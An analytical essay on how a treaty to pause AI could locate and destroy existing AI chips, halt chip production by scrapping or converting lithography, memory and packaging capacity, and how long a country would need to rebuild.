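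### From declaration to destruction

Governments would first order every owner above the threshold to declare its chips and their location. Five companies could declare most of the stock within days. The treaty could set deadlines by size, for example 10 days for sites with more than 100,000 H100-equivalents and another 30 days for those with more than 10,000. Inspectors could then start where most of the compute is, but the owners of smaller sites would have longer to hide their chips.

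Inspectors would check the declarations against sales records, since Nvidia and TSMC know how many chips they have delivered and to whom. For certain sales, American rules from January 2026 also require chipmakers to identify their customers and to prove that those customers identify their own. If chips were missing, the buyer would have fewer on site than it had bought. Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company, imported at least 136,000 Nvidia GPUs, but Nvidia found only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites, according to press reports cited in Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026). Investigators suspect that the rest may have gone to China.

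Customs data can reveal the same kind of mismatch between countries. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. Juniewicz notes in *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia* that this gap is consistent with more than $3 billion of smuggled chips. Inspectors can use such a discrepancy to identify which route to investigate, but not which building the chips are in.

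Electricity use can help investigators find AI chips. The New Carlisle data centre has a power capacity of about 1.1 gigawatts, or roughly 1.6 kilowatts per H100-equivalent. At that ratio, 10,000 H100-equivalents would need about 16 megawatts, as much as a small town, and intelligence agencies could probably find them. Sixteen would need about 25 kilowatts, which is unremarkable for a small business. This method probably stops being useful somewhere between 1,000 and 100 chips.

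It also misses chips that nobody has switched on. In November 2026, about 600,000 Nvidia H200s, each about as fast as an H100, were in storage in Hong Kong, waiting to go to mainland China, according to a Reuters report cited in *WHERE ARE THE CHIPS NOW?* (Crawford, 2026). They would have used almost no electricity, but reporters still found out about them. A secret stockpile needs drivers, guards and accountants, any of whom may talk. Scher and colleagues' methods for finding chips therefore include whistleblowers and challenge inspections, in which inspectors demand access to a suspected site.

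Once inspectors have located a large data centre, they could disconnect the power, seal the building and destroy the chips on site, which would leave fewer opportunities for theft than shipping them elsewhere. Owners of small clusters could bring their chips to a collection point, much as people hand in weapons during an amnesty.

Compensation would make owners less likely to resist, and it would also help inspectors find loose chips. Krueger's idea of paying above the market price makes most sense for chips that inspectors don't know about, because their owners can choose whether to come forward. The offer would have to exceed the black-market price. Smuggled servers sell for roughly 1.5 to 2 times the manufacturer's price, according to Epoch AI, and that premium would probably rise once production stopped. If the offer were highest in the first month and then fell, owners would have less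 reason to wait. Brokers who had broken export laws might care more about immunity from prosecution than about the money.

Governments would have to halt chip production before opening such a scheme, or manufacturers could make new chips and sell them to it at a profit. The treaty, or each country's law, would also have to settle who is paid for the chips of large owners. A data centre may belong partly to outside investors, and its chips may be collateral for a loan, in which case the lenders would want to be paid first.

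Destroying the chips is the easiest step. Inspectors would record each chip's serial number and watch it go through an industrial shredder. If the average chip counts as two H100-equivalents, a stock of 50 million H100-equivalents is about 25 million chips, and clearing it within a year would mean shredding almost 70,000 a day. Inspectors would then compare the serial numbers with the manufacturers' production records, most of which would come from a few plants because packaging is so concentrated in Taiwan. If a chip in those records had not been shredded, investigators would start with its last known buyer.

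### Could inspectors find 98.5 percent of the chips?

The AI Futures Project estimates that the United States and China could together locate 98.5 percent of existing chips. According to *Introducing Plan A*, most chips are in data centres that are hard to hide because they are the size of small cities and use as much electricity as a power plant produces. Inspectors would trace the others through the customer records of companies such as Nvidia and TSMC. For the remaining 1.5 percent, the project assumes the worst case, in which a government has hidden the chips and is using them to train military AI.

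The project applies the 1.5 percent figure to each country's own chips. China had roughly 1.8 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, including smuggled ones, and 1.5 percent of that is 27,000. If they were all linked together, they would need about 14 months to repeat the Grok 4 training run. The same percentage of the world's stock would be 300,000 H100-equivalents, which could repeat the run in about 39 days if they were all linked together.

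The smuggling figures are the best available test of the estimate, because they show how many chips have already gone missing from the manufacturers' records. Epoch AI's central estimate is that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, with a 90 percent range from 290,000 to 1.6 million. It used two methods. First, it added up the cases in indictments and news reports, which came to almost 300,000. It reduced this number to allow for false or exaggerated allegations, then scaled it up on the assumption that investigators notice about a quarter of all smuggling, which gave 530,000. Second, it multiplied the number of dealers in China by the amount each sells, which gave 700,000.

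The detection rate is the weakest part of the calculation. Epoch AI based it partly on the rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud, and allows for anything from 10 to 80 percent. But other sources give similar totals for smuggled chips. *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026) cites an estimate of over 450,000 smuggled in 2024 and 2025, counting physical chips, many of them faster than an H100. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026), from the industry newsletter SemiAnalysis, reports that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips have ended up in China. That would be about 950,000 H100-equivalents at New Carlisle's ratio of chips to power.

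If the figure of 660,000 smuggled chips is right, they made up more than a third of China's compute. Inspectors who wanted to find 98.5 percent of the total could miss only 27,000 chips. Even if China declared everything it had bought legally or made itself, they would still have to find 96 percent of the smuggled chips. They could not do this with customer records alone, because those end with the last legal buyer. In the largest smuggling case so far, prosecutors allege that employees of the server maker Supermicro sold $2.5 billion of servers to a front company, which passed most of them to brokers who sent them to China.

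But Chinese officials may be able to find chips that American officials cannot. Selling restricted chips is legal in China, and in 2024 Wall Street Journal reporters found more than 70 distributors advertising them online. If the Chinese government wanted the treaty to work, it could question those distributors and visit their customers. If it wanted to cheat, it would probably hold back its smuggled chips first, since no foreign company knows where they are. Plan A is meant to work even if China cheats, so 98.5 percent looks plausible for the United States and optimistic for China. If Krueger's figure of more than 99.9 percent also applied to China, inspectors would have to miss fewer than 2,000 chips there.

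Time might make smuggled chips a slightly smaller problem. The chips smuggled by the end of 2025 were about 3 percent of the world's stock then, but would be only a little over 1 percent of a stock of 50 million. This helps only if smuggling slows down, and there is no sign of that in the SemiAnalysis figure. American policymakers are considering technology that would let regulators check a chip's location, but it is most useful for chips still held by a cooperative owner.

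Nobody could confirm a figure as precise as 98.5 percent from public data. Most of the ranges in Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* run from about two-thirds to one and a half times the central estimate, and the database leaves out smaller chip designers. Inspectors would need the manufacturers' production records to know how many chips to look for. These should be fairly reliable for Nvidia and Google, but for Huawei the United States would have to trust Chinese records or find some way to check them.

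### Destroying everything, destroying most, or waiting

Governments could destroy nearly all the chips, destroy a fixed share of them, or stop production and let the existing ones wear out. If they destroyed 99 percent of a stock of 50 million H100-equivalents, 500,000 would remain worldwide, fewer than New Carlisle had in July 2026. Enforcement would also be simpler than under the other options, because any large cluster still running would break the treaty, whatever its owner used it for.

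The stock of AI chips has grown so quickly that destroying most of it would undo only a few years of growth. At 2.6-fold growth a year, destroying 62 percent of the chips would return the stock to its level one year earlier. Destroying 90 percent would undo about 2.4 years of growth, and destroying 99 percent a little under five. After a 90 percent cut, 5 million H100-equivalents would remain, as many as Google owned at the end of 2025, and inspectors would have to keep checking how people used them.

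Destroying only the chips that the leading AI developers use would not help much. Those developers had less than a quarter of the AI chips in operation at the end of 2025, and cloud companies could rent them some of the rest. If every country destroyed the same percentage of its chips, the United States would keep its lead of about seven to one over China. Letting each country keep the same small number of chips would eliminate that lead. That might appeal to China, but persuading the US government to agree would be much harder.

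Waiting for chips to wear out would avoid both the buyback and the demolition, but it could be slow, because the evidence suggests that most GPUs last longer than about five years. In 2024 Meta published failure data from 54 days of training its Llama 3 model on 16,384 H100s. Faulty GPUs interrupted the training 148 times, and faults in their memory caused another 72 interruptions. If each of these faults had destroyed a chip, the cluster would have lost about 9 percent of its chips a year, and 62 percent would still be working after five years. The true loss was probably lower, because many faults need only a restart or a repair. But these chips were fairly new, and failures may become more common with age. Epoch AI calls the lifetime of AI chips "a matter of controversy", but thinks that many of those sold in 2023 or earlier are still in service.

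Companies often retire working chips because newer ones do the same job more cheaply. Under a production ban, owners couldn't buy newer chips, so they would look after their old ones and repair them with parts from broken ones. At a loss of 9 percent a year, a stock of 50 million would shrink to about 31 million in five years, which is still more than the world had at the end of 2025. It would take almost 50 years to fall by 99 percent. Even if half the remaining chips failed every five years, that would take 33 years.

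Waiting also favours cheats, since a chip stored unused probably ages much more slowly than one in constant use. A more sensible compromise would be to buy and shred the chips in the largest data centres immediately and let old, small clusters wear out. That would remove most of the compute quickly and spare inspectors thousands of minor disputes, although the small clusters would still have to count towards each country's limit.

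Under any of these options, production has to stop as well. The industry is on course to add about 30 million H100-equivalents in 2026. If governments destroyed 90 percent of a stock of 50 million but left the fabs running at that rate, the industry could replace the loss in 18 months.

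## Which factories and machines would have to go

Stopping production could mean closing a few dozen buildings or most of the world's chip industry, depending on which machines the treaty covers. Most proposals start with EUV lithography machines, because only ASML makes them and all leading AI chips depend on them.

### Inside an EUV machine

Light with a wavelength of 13.5 nm is difficult to produce. In ASML's machines, a generator shoots tiny droplets of molten tin through a vacuum at 70 metres per second. A weak laser pulse flattens each droplet, and a much stronger pulse turns it into plasma, a gas so hot that its atoms have lost some of their electrons. The plasma gives off EUV light. According to ASML, the generator repeats this 50,000 times a second.

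The first mirror, which Bits&Chips' *Tracing the path of light through an EUV scanner* compares to the inside of a headlight, gathers the light and sends it to other mirrors. Their coatings of many thin layers reflect 13.5 nm light and little else. Each mirror still absorbs about 30 percent of the light that reaches it, so only about 2 percent remains after 11 reflections (0.7^11 ≈ 0.02), which is why the source has to be so powerful.

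On its way to the wafer, the light bounces off the mask, a plate that carries the pattern for one layer of the chip. The remaining mirrors shrink the pattern and focus it on the wafer, which lies on a moving stage. After each exposure, the stage shifts the wafer so the machine can print another copy beside the last. Current machines process more than 170 wafers an hour, according to IEEE's *Extreme Ultraviolet Lithography*.

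ASML assembles the machines in the Netherlands but depends on others for the hardest parts. Zeiss makes the mirrors, and another German company, Trumpf, makes the 30-kilowatt laser. World of Photonics credits a German research institute, Fraunhofer IOF, with helping to develop the optical system. Much of the expertise in light sources came from Cymer, an American company that ASML bought. ASML spent more than €6 billion on EUV research over 17 years.

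ASML shipped 44 EUV machines in 2024 and 48 in 2025, Tom's Hardware reports. It expects to ship about 65 of the standard type in 2026, according to StatementDog's *艾司摩爾 (ASML) 2026 Q2 法說會逐字稿*, a summary of a call with investors. ASML's annual figures since 2017 total a little over 300 machines through 2025, so the total should reach about 370 by the end of 2026. At 65 a year, ASML could replace all of them in less than six years. A treaty that scrapped the machines in the fabs would therefore also have to close ASML's assembly halls and the Zeiss and Trumpf workshops that supply them.

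Most of the machines are in Taiwan and South Korea. The United States, Japan and Ireland have smaller numbers, and ASML has never delivered one to mainland China. Many of the machines print memory chips rather than processors. Makers of processors and other logic chips accounted for 66 percent of ASML's system sales in 2025, but by April 2026 memory manufacturers provided most of its revenue, according to heise online's *Lithography systems*. Inspectors would therefore have to visit the memory manufacturers SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron as well as TSMC.

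Overlooking even one EUV machine could matter. Running non-stop at half speed (85 wafers an hour), it could perform about 61,000 wafer exposures a month. If a chip needs 15 EUV layers, that would be enough for about 4,000 finished wafers. Each wafer has room for roughly 60 processors the size of an H100, so if half of them worked, the machine could support production of about 120,000 processors a month. A covert fab would still need hundreds of other machines, a supply of memory and people able to run the process.

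### Disabling, removing or scrapping a machine

In May 2024 Bloomberg reported, citing anonymous sources, that ASML could remotely disable its EUV machines if China invaded Taiwan. ASML had reassured the Dutch government about this when officials raised the threat, according to the South China Morning Post's version of the report. ASML, TSMC and the Dutch trade ministry declined to comment. PauseAI nevertheless concludes that in some important ways "the Pause button is already built".

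A remote shut-off could stop the most advanced production on the first day of a treaty, before any inspector arrived. But ASML and the Dutch government could presumably switch the machines back on, and the other parties would have to trust them not to. The reports of a shut-off also concern only EUV machines.

Withdrawing maintenance would take longer but affect more equipment. EUV machines need many technicians and would stop working without them, according to Evertiq's *ASML*. Older machines also depend on foreign parts and servicing. Patel, Eliahou Ontiveros and Kundojjala (2024) estimated in *Fab Whack-A-Mole* that if the United States required a licence for any equipment with American content, existing Chinese fabs could be severely handicapped or even unable to operate within six months. Those fabs have no EUV machines, however.

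Governments could also dismantle the machines and move them to a guarded storage site, perhaps in a neutral country. An EUV machine weighs 200 tons and is the size of a school bus, according to If Anyone Builds It's *What Would It Take to Shut Down Global AI Development?*, so thieves could hardly take one unnoticed. But a government could still seize the site, and would then only have to reinstall the machines.

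Scrapping removes that option, provided it includes spare parts and half-built machines. The mirrors and light sources matter most, because few companies can make them. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, If Anyone Builds It's online version of the MIRI draft, has a rule for AI chips that would suit lithography machines too. Under this rule, a broken chip counts as a working one until inspectors certify its destruction, and nobody may salvage its components without permission.

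### Printing fine patterns without EUV

Destroying every EUV machine would not end the production of AI chips, because DUV machines can print much finer patterns than their wavelength suggests. Engineers measure a pattern by its pitch, the distance from one line to the next. The Rayleigh criterion gives the smallest half-pitch that a machine can print in one exposure:

half-pitch = k × wavelength ÷ numerical aperture

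The numerical aperture describes how wide a cone of light the optics can focus, and k depends on the process but cannot fall below 0.25. The best DUV machines are immersion models, which reach an aperture of 1.35 by keeping a film of water between the lens and the wafer. Their limit is 0.25 × 193 ÷ 1.35 = 36 nm, or a pitch of about 71 nm. A standard EUV machine has an aperture of only 0.33, but its limit is 0.25 × 13.5 ÷ 0.33 = 10 nm, or a pitch of about 20 nm. Real processes don't quite reach these limits, and the practical minimum pitch for DUV is about 80 nm.

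Besides splitting a dense pattern across several exposures, a fab can get around the DUV limit by printing one coarse pattern and multiplying its lines. Ahmad and Wagner (2026), in *Is SMIC N+3's Metal Pitch Smaller than Intel 18A's?*, inferred from cross-sections of a Huawei phone processor that SMIC does this for its transistors. SMIC prints ridges 128 nm apart. It then coats their sides with a film and removes the ridges, leaving two thin walls per ridge, at an average pitch of 64 nm. Repeating the process with those walls as the new ridges halves the pitch again, to 32 nm.

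Each round adds steps, cost and chances for error. Further masks have to cut the lines in the right places, and a misalignment of a few nanometres can ruin the chip. But SMIC has made the method work. Its latest process, N+3, fits 113 million transistors into a square millimetre, slightly more than the 108 million of TSMC's 6 nm process, which uses EUV.

TSMC made Nvidia's A100, released in 2020, on a 7 nm process without EUV. According to PauseAI, OpenAI trained GPT-4 on 25,000 A100s, so under an EUV ban the world could still make the hardware for at least that level of AI. The table compares the A100 and two earlier chips with the H100, using Nvidia's published figures for 16-bit operations and the maximum power of the chips alone.

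| Chip | Process | Speed (10^12 FLOP per second) | Chips needed to match one H100 | Their combined power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P100 | 16 nm, DUV | 21 | 47 | 14 kW |
| V100 | 12 nm, DUV | 125 | 7.9 | 2.4 kW |
| A100 | 7 nm, DUV | 312 | 3.2 | 1.3 kW |
| H100 | 5 nm class, EUV | 990 | 1 | 0.7 kW |

A cluster of 100,000 H100s would draw 70 megawatts. Matching its performance would take about 317,000 A100s drawing 127 megawatts, or 792,000 V100s drawing 238 megawatts. In practice the gap would be wider, because larger clusters lose more time to communication between chips. Older chips would make a large training run more expensive and easier to detect, but a rich country could still carry one out.

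The best AI chip that a fab could make at 16 nm today would be much better than the P100, because chip designs have improved. TSMC's 12 nm process, used for the V100, is only a refinement of the 16 nm process used for the P100, yet the V100 was six times as fast at the same power. Most of the gain came from adding circuits designed for the matrix multiplications that AI relies on. Designers would still know how to add these circuits after a treaty, so fabs limited to an old process could make better AI chips than they did when it was new.

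### What China makes without EUV

SMIC is the most important test of an EUV-only treaty, because it already makes AI chips under roughly the conditions such a treaty would create. Estimates of its capacity differ widely. KrASIA's *China aims for fivefold increase in advanced chip output*, a reprinted Nikkei Asia report, puts China's output of chips with 7 nm and 5 nm-class performance at under 20,000 wafers, presumably per month, with a target of 100,000 within one to two years. SemiAnalysis forecast that SMIC alone would have capacity for 45,000 a month by the end of 2025, 60,000 in 2026 and 80,000 in 2027. The estimates may differ partly because the first is of actual output and the second is of capacity.

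Demand exceeds supply on either estimate. Fifteen Chinese AI chip companies are competing for SMIC's 7 nm-class capacity (Liang and Li, 2026, *China's AI chip race leaves 15 chipmakers chasing SMIC's 7nm capacity*). Ahmad and Wagner report that SMIC is also licensing its two latest processes to the Hua Hong group on the government's orders. According to heise online's *China's #2 chipmaker reportedly starts 7nm production*, Hua Hong is expected to reach several thousand wafers a month by the end of 2026.

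Epoch AI estimates that Huawei, China's leading AI chip designer, will produce 1.5 million AI chips in 2026. Its newest chip, the Ascend 950, is about half as fast as an H100. The 1.5 million chips would amount to 880,000 H100-equivalents, less than 4 percent of Nvidia's output. But if governments had destroyed 99 percent of a world stock of 50 million H100-equivalents under a treaty, Huawei could more than double what was left within a year. If a year's production were linked together and worked as efficiently as H100s, it could repeat the Grok 4 training run in about 13 days.

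Huawei's chips may not work so well. DeepSeek tried to train a model on them, but even with Huawei's engineers on site it could not complete a training run and went back to Nvidia chips. The 2026 figure also includes chips that use stockpiled or smuggled foreign memory. Epoch AI expects that with only Chinese high-bandwidth memory, Huawei would reach just under 1 million H100-equivalents a year in 2028, which would delay the problem by about two years.

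China would give up no EUV machines under such a treaty, while Taiwan, South Korea and the United States would lose their best fabs. Those three would have little apparent reason to agree. TSMC and Intel could also return to making 7 nm-class chips with DUV, so the treaty would slow AI hardware without stopping it.

### Four possible cut-off lines

A broader treaty could ban all production at or below a chosen node. The table lists four possible cutoffs, and the losses in each row add to those in the rows above. Existing devices would keep working under any of these cutoffs but would become increasingly hard to replace.

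| What the treaty bans | AI chips that fabs could still make | Other goods that lose supply |
|---|---|---|
| EUV only | A100-class chips; Huawei's Ascend 950 | The newest phones, laptops and server processors; much of the latest memory |
| 7 nm and below | V100-class chips; AI chips at 14 nm | Most other new smartphones and servers; games consoles; some driver-assistance computers |
| 28 nm and below | Much slower chips at 40 nm and above | Nearly all other smartphones, PCs and servers; Wi-Fi and mobile-network equipment; car displays and cameras; computers in medical scanners |
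| Everything that needs DUV | Practically none of use for large models | Most car and factory controllers; household appliances; many medical monitors and implants |

A ban on making chips at 7 nm and below would stop Huawei's current chips and any new A100s. PauseAI points out that the American company Groq made its AI chip at 14 nm, so some AI chip production could continue. The main weakness of this ban is that fabs use the same immersion DUV machines at 28 nm and 7 nm. Inspectors would have to check what each fab was making, or governments would have to remove machines that ordinary chips also need.

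Chinese fabs have already exploited this weakness in American export controls. Patel and colleagues describe two SMIC buildings joined by an automated overhead track that can carry wafers between them. American sanctions covered the building that made advanced chips, but the other building could import tools for older processes. Patel and colleagues conclude that governments should treat all fabs in China as interchangeable and assume that they cannot control how a fab uses a tool once it arrives.

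Node labels are also easy to change. The Chinese memory maker CXMT renamed a process from 17 or 18.5 nm to 19 nm, and after American officials changed how they measured it, the unchanged process fell outside the controls. A ban on "7 nm and below" would also miss the Samsung process, labelled 8 nm, that Nvidia used for gaming cards in 2020. A treaty would do better to limit measured quantities, such as transistor density or the pitch of the finest wires.

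*Article II* of MIRI's treaty (If Anyone Builds It) uses 28 nm to define "advanced computer chips", with AI chips as a subset, but the treaty does not ban chips at that size or smaller. Members may freely trade advanced chips other than AI chips, and the equipment to make them, among themselves. They need authorisation only to sell to countries outside the treaty. The second commenter on the AI Futures Project's announcement of *AI 2040* cited the treaty as an example of restricting chips at 28 nm and smaller.

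An actual ban at 28 nm would go much further than MIRI proposes. Hardware from about 2010 is the best guide to what would remain. Nvidia's GTX 580, a 40 nm gaming card from that year, performed about 1.6 × 10^12 operations per second, so matching an H100 would take more than 600 of them. In 2012 researchers used two of these cards to train AlexNet, the image-recognition network that helped start the present wave of AI. New designs at 40 nm would be considerably faster, but training a current frontier model on them would require a huge and conspicuous installation.

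Removing all DUV machines would affect goods that have nothing to do with advanced AI. SMIC makes all its chips without EUV, so its sales give an idea of which goods. In the second quarter of 2026, 44 percent of its revenue came from consumer electronics, 17 percent from smartphones, 17 percent from industrial and automotive customers, 16 percent from computers and tablets, and 7 percent from connected and wearable devices, according to Gasgoo's *SMIC Q2 China Revenue Surges 22%!* (2026).

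To enforce the limit by removing machines, governments could ban immersion DUV and allow older "dry" DUV. That would take most production back to around 65 nm, or somewhat finer with several passes. Car and appliance controllers could still be made with such processes, though many would need new designs. The ban would require destroying many more machines than an EUV ban. ASML shipped 131 immersion machines in 2025, nearly three times as many as EUV machines, and the Japanese company Nikon makes them too.

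### Memory and packaging as targets

High-bandwidth memory is a more selective target than lithography, because AI chips use nearly all of it. Stacking the memory chips is a separate step from making them, so governments could scrap the stacking lines and leave the ordinary memory fabs running. The supply of memory for phones and laptops might even grow at first, because manufacturers could make ordinary memory from the wafers that now go into stacked memory.

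In Epoch AI's account, memory is the main limit on Huawei's production, so destroying the stacking lines in China as well would hurt it badly. But Huawei has already designed around the shortage. One version of the Ascend 950 probably uses memory closer to phone memory, and Huawei reportedly plans to ship 750,000 of them in 2026. This version has half the memory bandwidth of Huawei's previous flagship, so it is less suitable for generating text but still useful for processing a user's input. A treaty could not ban phone-type memory without stopping phone production.

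Advanced packaging is a similar target. Fabs can't print a die larger than about 850 square millimetres, so the largest AI chips combine several dies in one package. Huawei depends on packaging even more than Nvidia does. It plans to quadruple its chips' performance by 2028, but SMIC's next process should increase transistor density by only about 20 percent. Most of the improvement therefore has to come from making dies larger and putting more of them in each package.

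Destroying packaging lines would also affect some server and desktop processors made of several dies. The bigger drawback is that packaging machines are less exotic than EUV lithography machines, so a country could probably replace them sooner. Some AI chips also don't need the most advanced packaging. Groq's 14 nm chip, for example, keeps its data in memory on the processor itself. Scrapping memory-stacking and packaging lines would work best alongside limits on the processors.

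### Converting fabs instead of demolishing them

Governments could also leave the fabs standing and forbid them to make AI chips, which is MIRI's fallback if inspectors cannot track new AI chips. Phone and computer makers could then keep their suppliers, and taxpayers would have fewer factories to buy out.

*If Anyone Builds It* argues that inspectors could easily tell AI chips from phone chips because AI chips have large high-bandwidth memory and specialised matrix-multiplication circuits. Scher and colleagues are less confident, noting that it is hard to judge what a chip does from its appearance. Both can be right, because a finished AI processor surrounded by stacked memory is easy to recognise but a bare die halfway through production is not. Many phone processors also contain small AI units, and gaming chips can be powerful enough to train models. Inspectors would need to see the designs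 and masks, and the treaty would have to limit how fast a permitted chip could be.

Conversion is also easy to reverse, which is a bigger problem. A 5 nm-class fab uses the same machines for phone processors and AI processors, so its owner could switch back with a new set of masks. If the government had kept suitable designs, the only real delay might be the several months that wafers take to pass through a fab. A fab that processed 20,000 wafers a month could make about 600,000 working H100-sized processors a month, assuming 60 per wafer and that half of them worked. One month's output could match all the compute left after a 99 percent cut.

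Those processors would be of little use without memory and packaging. Converting the processor fabs and scrapping the lines that stack memory and package AI chips would therefore do the least harm to consumers. A government that broke the treaty would have to rebuild those lines before it could make modern AI chips in large numbers, though it could make cruder ones sooner. This combination gives less protection than scrapping the lithography machines, and inspectors would have to stay permanently. MIRI's draft would end monitoring once inspectors were satisfied with a fab's conversion, but that makes sense only if the fab has lost its advanced machines, not just changed its product.

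### Would consumers lose little besides AI?

Krueger's plan would remove the most advanced fabs. He argues that phones and laptops have not improved much recently, so people would lose little besides AI if a decade of hardware progress were undone. That claim is most plausible if the treaty converts fabs instead, since new phones and laptops could then stay much as they are.

Huawei's phones offer some support for this. Its Kirin 9030 Pro processor, made without EUV, performs about as well as the best Android phones of three years earlier, according to Ahmad and Wagner. Most people could live with that, but the loss in efficiency is larger. One of Apple's low-power cores is 20 percent faster than Huawei's fastest core on a standard test while drawing 1 watt instead of 4.5, so it does more than five times as much work for the same energy. Some of that gap comes from Apple's better designs,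 but under an EUV ban phones would still run hotter and have shorter battery life, and data centres would use more electricity for ordinary web services.

Krueger's argument also assumes that someone could make enough of these slightly older chips. TSMC's most advanced 3 nm process fits about twice as many transistors per unit area as SMIC's N+3, so moving a processor back to a 7 nm-class process without simplifying it would require roughly twice as much silicon. Each wafer would also need more passes through the DUV machines. Older fabs have little spare capacity. SMIC was running at 93.7 percent of capacity and raising its prices in the second quarter of 2026, according to *SMIC posts record $3B quarter and hikes wafer prices* (James, 2026). For several years, the main effect on consumers would probably be shortages and high prices, with hospitals and carmakers bidding against phone companies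 for the same chips.

Going back a decade would mean returning to the 16 nm and 14 nm processes of 2016. Phones from that year could handle maps, video and messaging, but the world has far too little capacity at those nodes to supply today's phones, cars and servers. If the treaty banned processes at 28 nm and below, Krueger's claim would clearly be wrong, because the ban would end the supply of almost all modern computers. Governments could reduce the shortages by building more DUV fabs before closing the EUV ones, but the new fabs could also make A100-class chips.

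## How long rebuilding would take

The July commenter estimated that getting back to cutting-edge AI would take 10 to 20 years, but gave no breakdown. That estimate is about right if the treaty has closed the companies that make lithography machines and dispersed their engineers. If those companies survive, four to eight years is more likely. If DUV fabs are still running, a country can make AI chips at roughly the level of Nvidia's A100 without rebuilding anything.

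### Stages that can overlap

A country starting again would need lithography machines, a fab, a process that produces enough working chips, chip designs, data centres and finally a training run. Much of this work can go on at the same time, so the slowest part matters most:

rebuild time = longest of (machines, fab, chip design, data centres) + raising yield + making enough chips + training

Data centres are unlikely to be the slowest part to rebuild. Patel and colleagues estimated in 2024 that Chinese companies could convert aluminium mills, which already have huge power connections, into data centres in under six months. Inspectors who had shredded the chips would probably have left the old data-centre buildings standing.

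A new AI chip takes perhaps two years to design. The old designs would survive as files, but engineers tailor each design to a particular manufacturing process and would have to redo part of the work for a different one. They could finish before the fab was built.

Fabs take longer. TSMC broke ground on its first 5 nm plant, in the Taiwanese city of Tainan, in January 2018 and began mass production there in the first half of 2020. Its first Japanese fab, which uses much older processes, took from April 2022 to December 2024. TSMC announced its first Arizona fab in May 2020, began building it in 2021 and reached volume production at the end of 2024, after delays that it blamed on a shortage of skilled workers. The time from the start of construction to production therefore ranged from a little over two years to about three and a half. TSMC could buy the equipment for all three fabs from existing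 suppliers.

Extra workers would speed up rebuilding only up to a point. Intel expected its Fab 42 in Arizona to take about 10.5 million hours of work, according to *Slowing Moore's Law*. That is about a year's work for 5,000 people if they could all work at once, but some jobs can't start until others are finished. For example, workers can't fit out a cleanroom before the building has a roof. Even a half-finished building may not save much time, since Intel stopped work on Fab 42 in 2014, resumed in 2017 and started production only in 2020.

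A new process yields many faulty chips at first. Engineers run wafers through it, trace the defects, adjust the equipment and try again. This work has typically taken one to two years at the leading edge, but it goes faster when an experienced team copies a process that already works. In October 2024 a TSMC executive said that early yields in Arizona were about four percentage points higher than at comparable plants in Taiwan.

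### The history of EUV

Lithography machines would take the longest to rebuild if their makers had closed. EUV lithography has been fully developed only once, and that took more than 30 years, according to *Making EUV* (Hofman 2022), ASML's own history of the project.

| Year | Step | Years until the first product |
|---|---|---|
| 1986 | Hiroo Kinoshita presents EUV images to sceptical colleagues in Japan | 33 |
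| 1997 | ASML starts its EUV programme | 22 |
| 2001 | ASML gives a small team the job of building a prototype | 18 |
| 2006 | ASML ships prototypes to research centres in Belgium and New York | 13 |
| 2010 | Samsung receives a pre-production machine | 9 |
| 2013 | ASML ships the first production machine | 6 |
| 2019 | Samsung sells the first phones with chips made using EUV | 0 |

A country repeating this work could skip much of the early research. Scientists tried wavelengths from 4 to 40 nm before settling on 13.5 nm, and spent years persuading companies and governments to fund the work. A new programme would know which wavelength and light source to use, so it would start roughly where ASML was in 2001, with much more money. ASML gave its prototype team only modest resources and later almost ran out of money, according to heise online's *China is said to have a functioning EUV lithography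 system*.

The later delays would be harder to avoid. Zeiss solved the optics fairly quickly, though ASML had expected them to be the main problem. The light source held the project up for years, because ASML needed 250 watts of EUV light to print 125 wafers an hour and its early sources fell far short. Chipmakers then needed one or two process generations to adapt their photoresists, masks and design software. Jos Benschop, who started ASML's programme, had predicted volume production in 2006, but it didn't begin until 2019.

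Output also grew slowly. ASML shipped its 100th EUV machine in December 2020, ten years after the first pre-production model. In 2022 it was trying to increase production from 40 machines a year to about 60, and the main obstacle was its suppliers' capacity. A government that wanted chips for a single AI project would need far fewer, since one good machine could support production of more than 100,000 large processors a month.

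### China's attempt to build its own machine

China's attempt to build an EUV machine is the best current test of how fast a determined state can repeat ASML's work. StratNews Global's *China’s ‘Manhattan Project’ Targets Semiconductors*, which draws on a Reuters investigation, says scientists in Shenzhen finished a prototype in early 2025, about six years into a secret government programme. Huawei helps coordinate the work, which involves thousands of engineers. The prototype had produced EUV light but not a working chip when Reuters reported on it in December 2025.

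The government wants working chips by 2028. Modern Diplomacy's *The AI Chip Arms Race* (2025) gives 2030 as a more realistic date. The Economist's *Has China obtained the world's most important machine?* (July 2026) reports that most industry experts consider 2028 unrealistic and think a fully functional machine could take another decade, though they concede that progress has been faster than they expected. Counting from 2019, these dates imply 9, 11 or about 17 years in total.

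The news from October 2026 does not settle the matter. Richard Yu, who runs Huawei's consumer business, confirmed that China was developing EUV lithography, according to *Huawei bestätigt die Entwicklung chinesischer EUV-Lithografie* (WinFuture, 2026). A Shanghai start-up, Langdao Silex, presented a light source that it said contained 90 percent Chinese parts. Li (2026) reported in *China's 90%-localized EUV light source debuts at 15W* that it produces 15 watts and is three to five years from mass production. Experts interviewed for *China talks up EUV progress, but gap with ASML remains wide* (Jo, 2026) doubted that China could develop a viable machine within a decade. One of them, Ahn Jin-ho of Hanyang University in Seoul, suspected that the announcements were partly meant to persuade the United States to lift its export restrictions.

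Fifteen watts is 6 percent of the power ASML needed. If printing speed falls in proportion, a machine with this source would print seven or eight wafers an hour instead of 125. No commercial fab would want it, but a government determined to make AI chips might. With the same allowances for downtime and faulty chips as in the estimate for a standard EUV machine, one such machine could support about 5,400 large processors a month, and ten could support about 650,000 a year. That is more than the 500,000 H100-equivalents left worldwide after a 99 percent cut.

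Forecasts about commercially viable machines may therefore overstate how long a treaty would hold back a state that did not care about cost. But the light source is only one part of the machine, and China seems to be struggling most with the optics, which Zeiss makes for ASML. Even China's leading home-built DUV machine uses Zeiss lenses, according to a Financial Times investigation summarised in *China's answer to ASML runs on German lenses* (Stanciuc, 2026). Zeiss says it sells lithography optics only to ASML.

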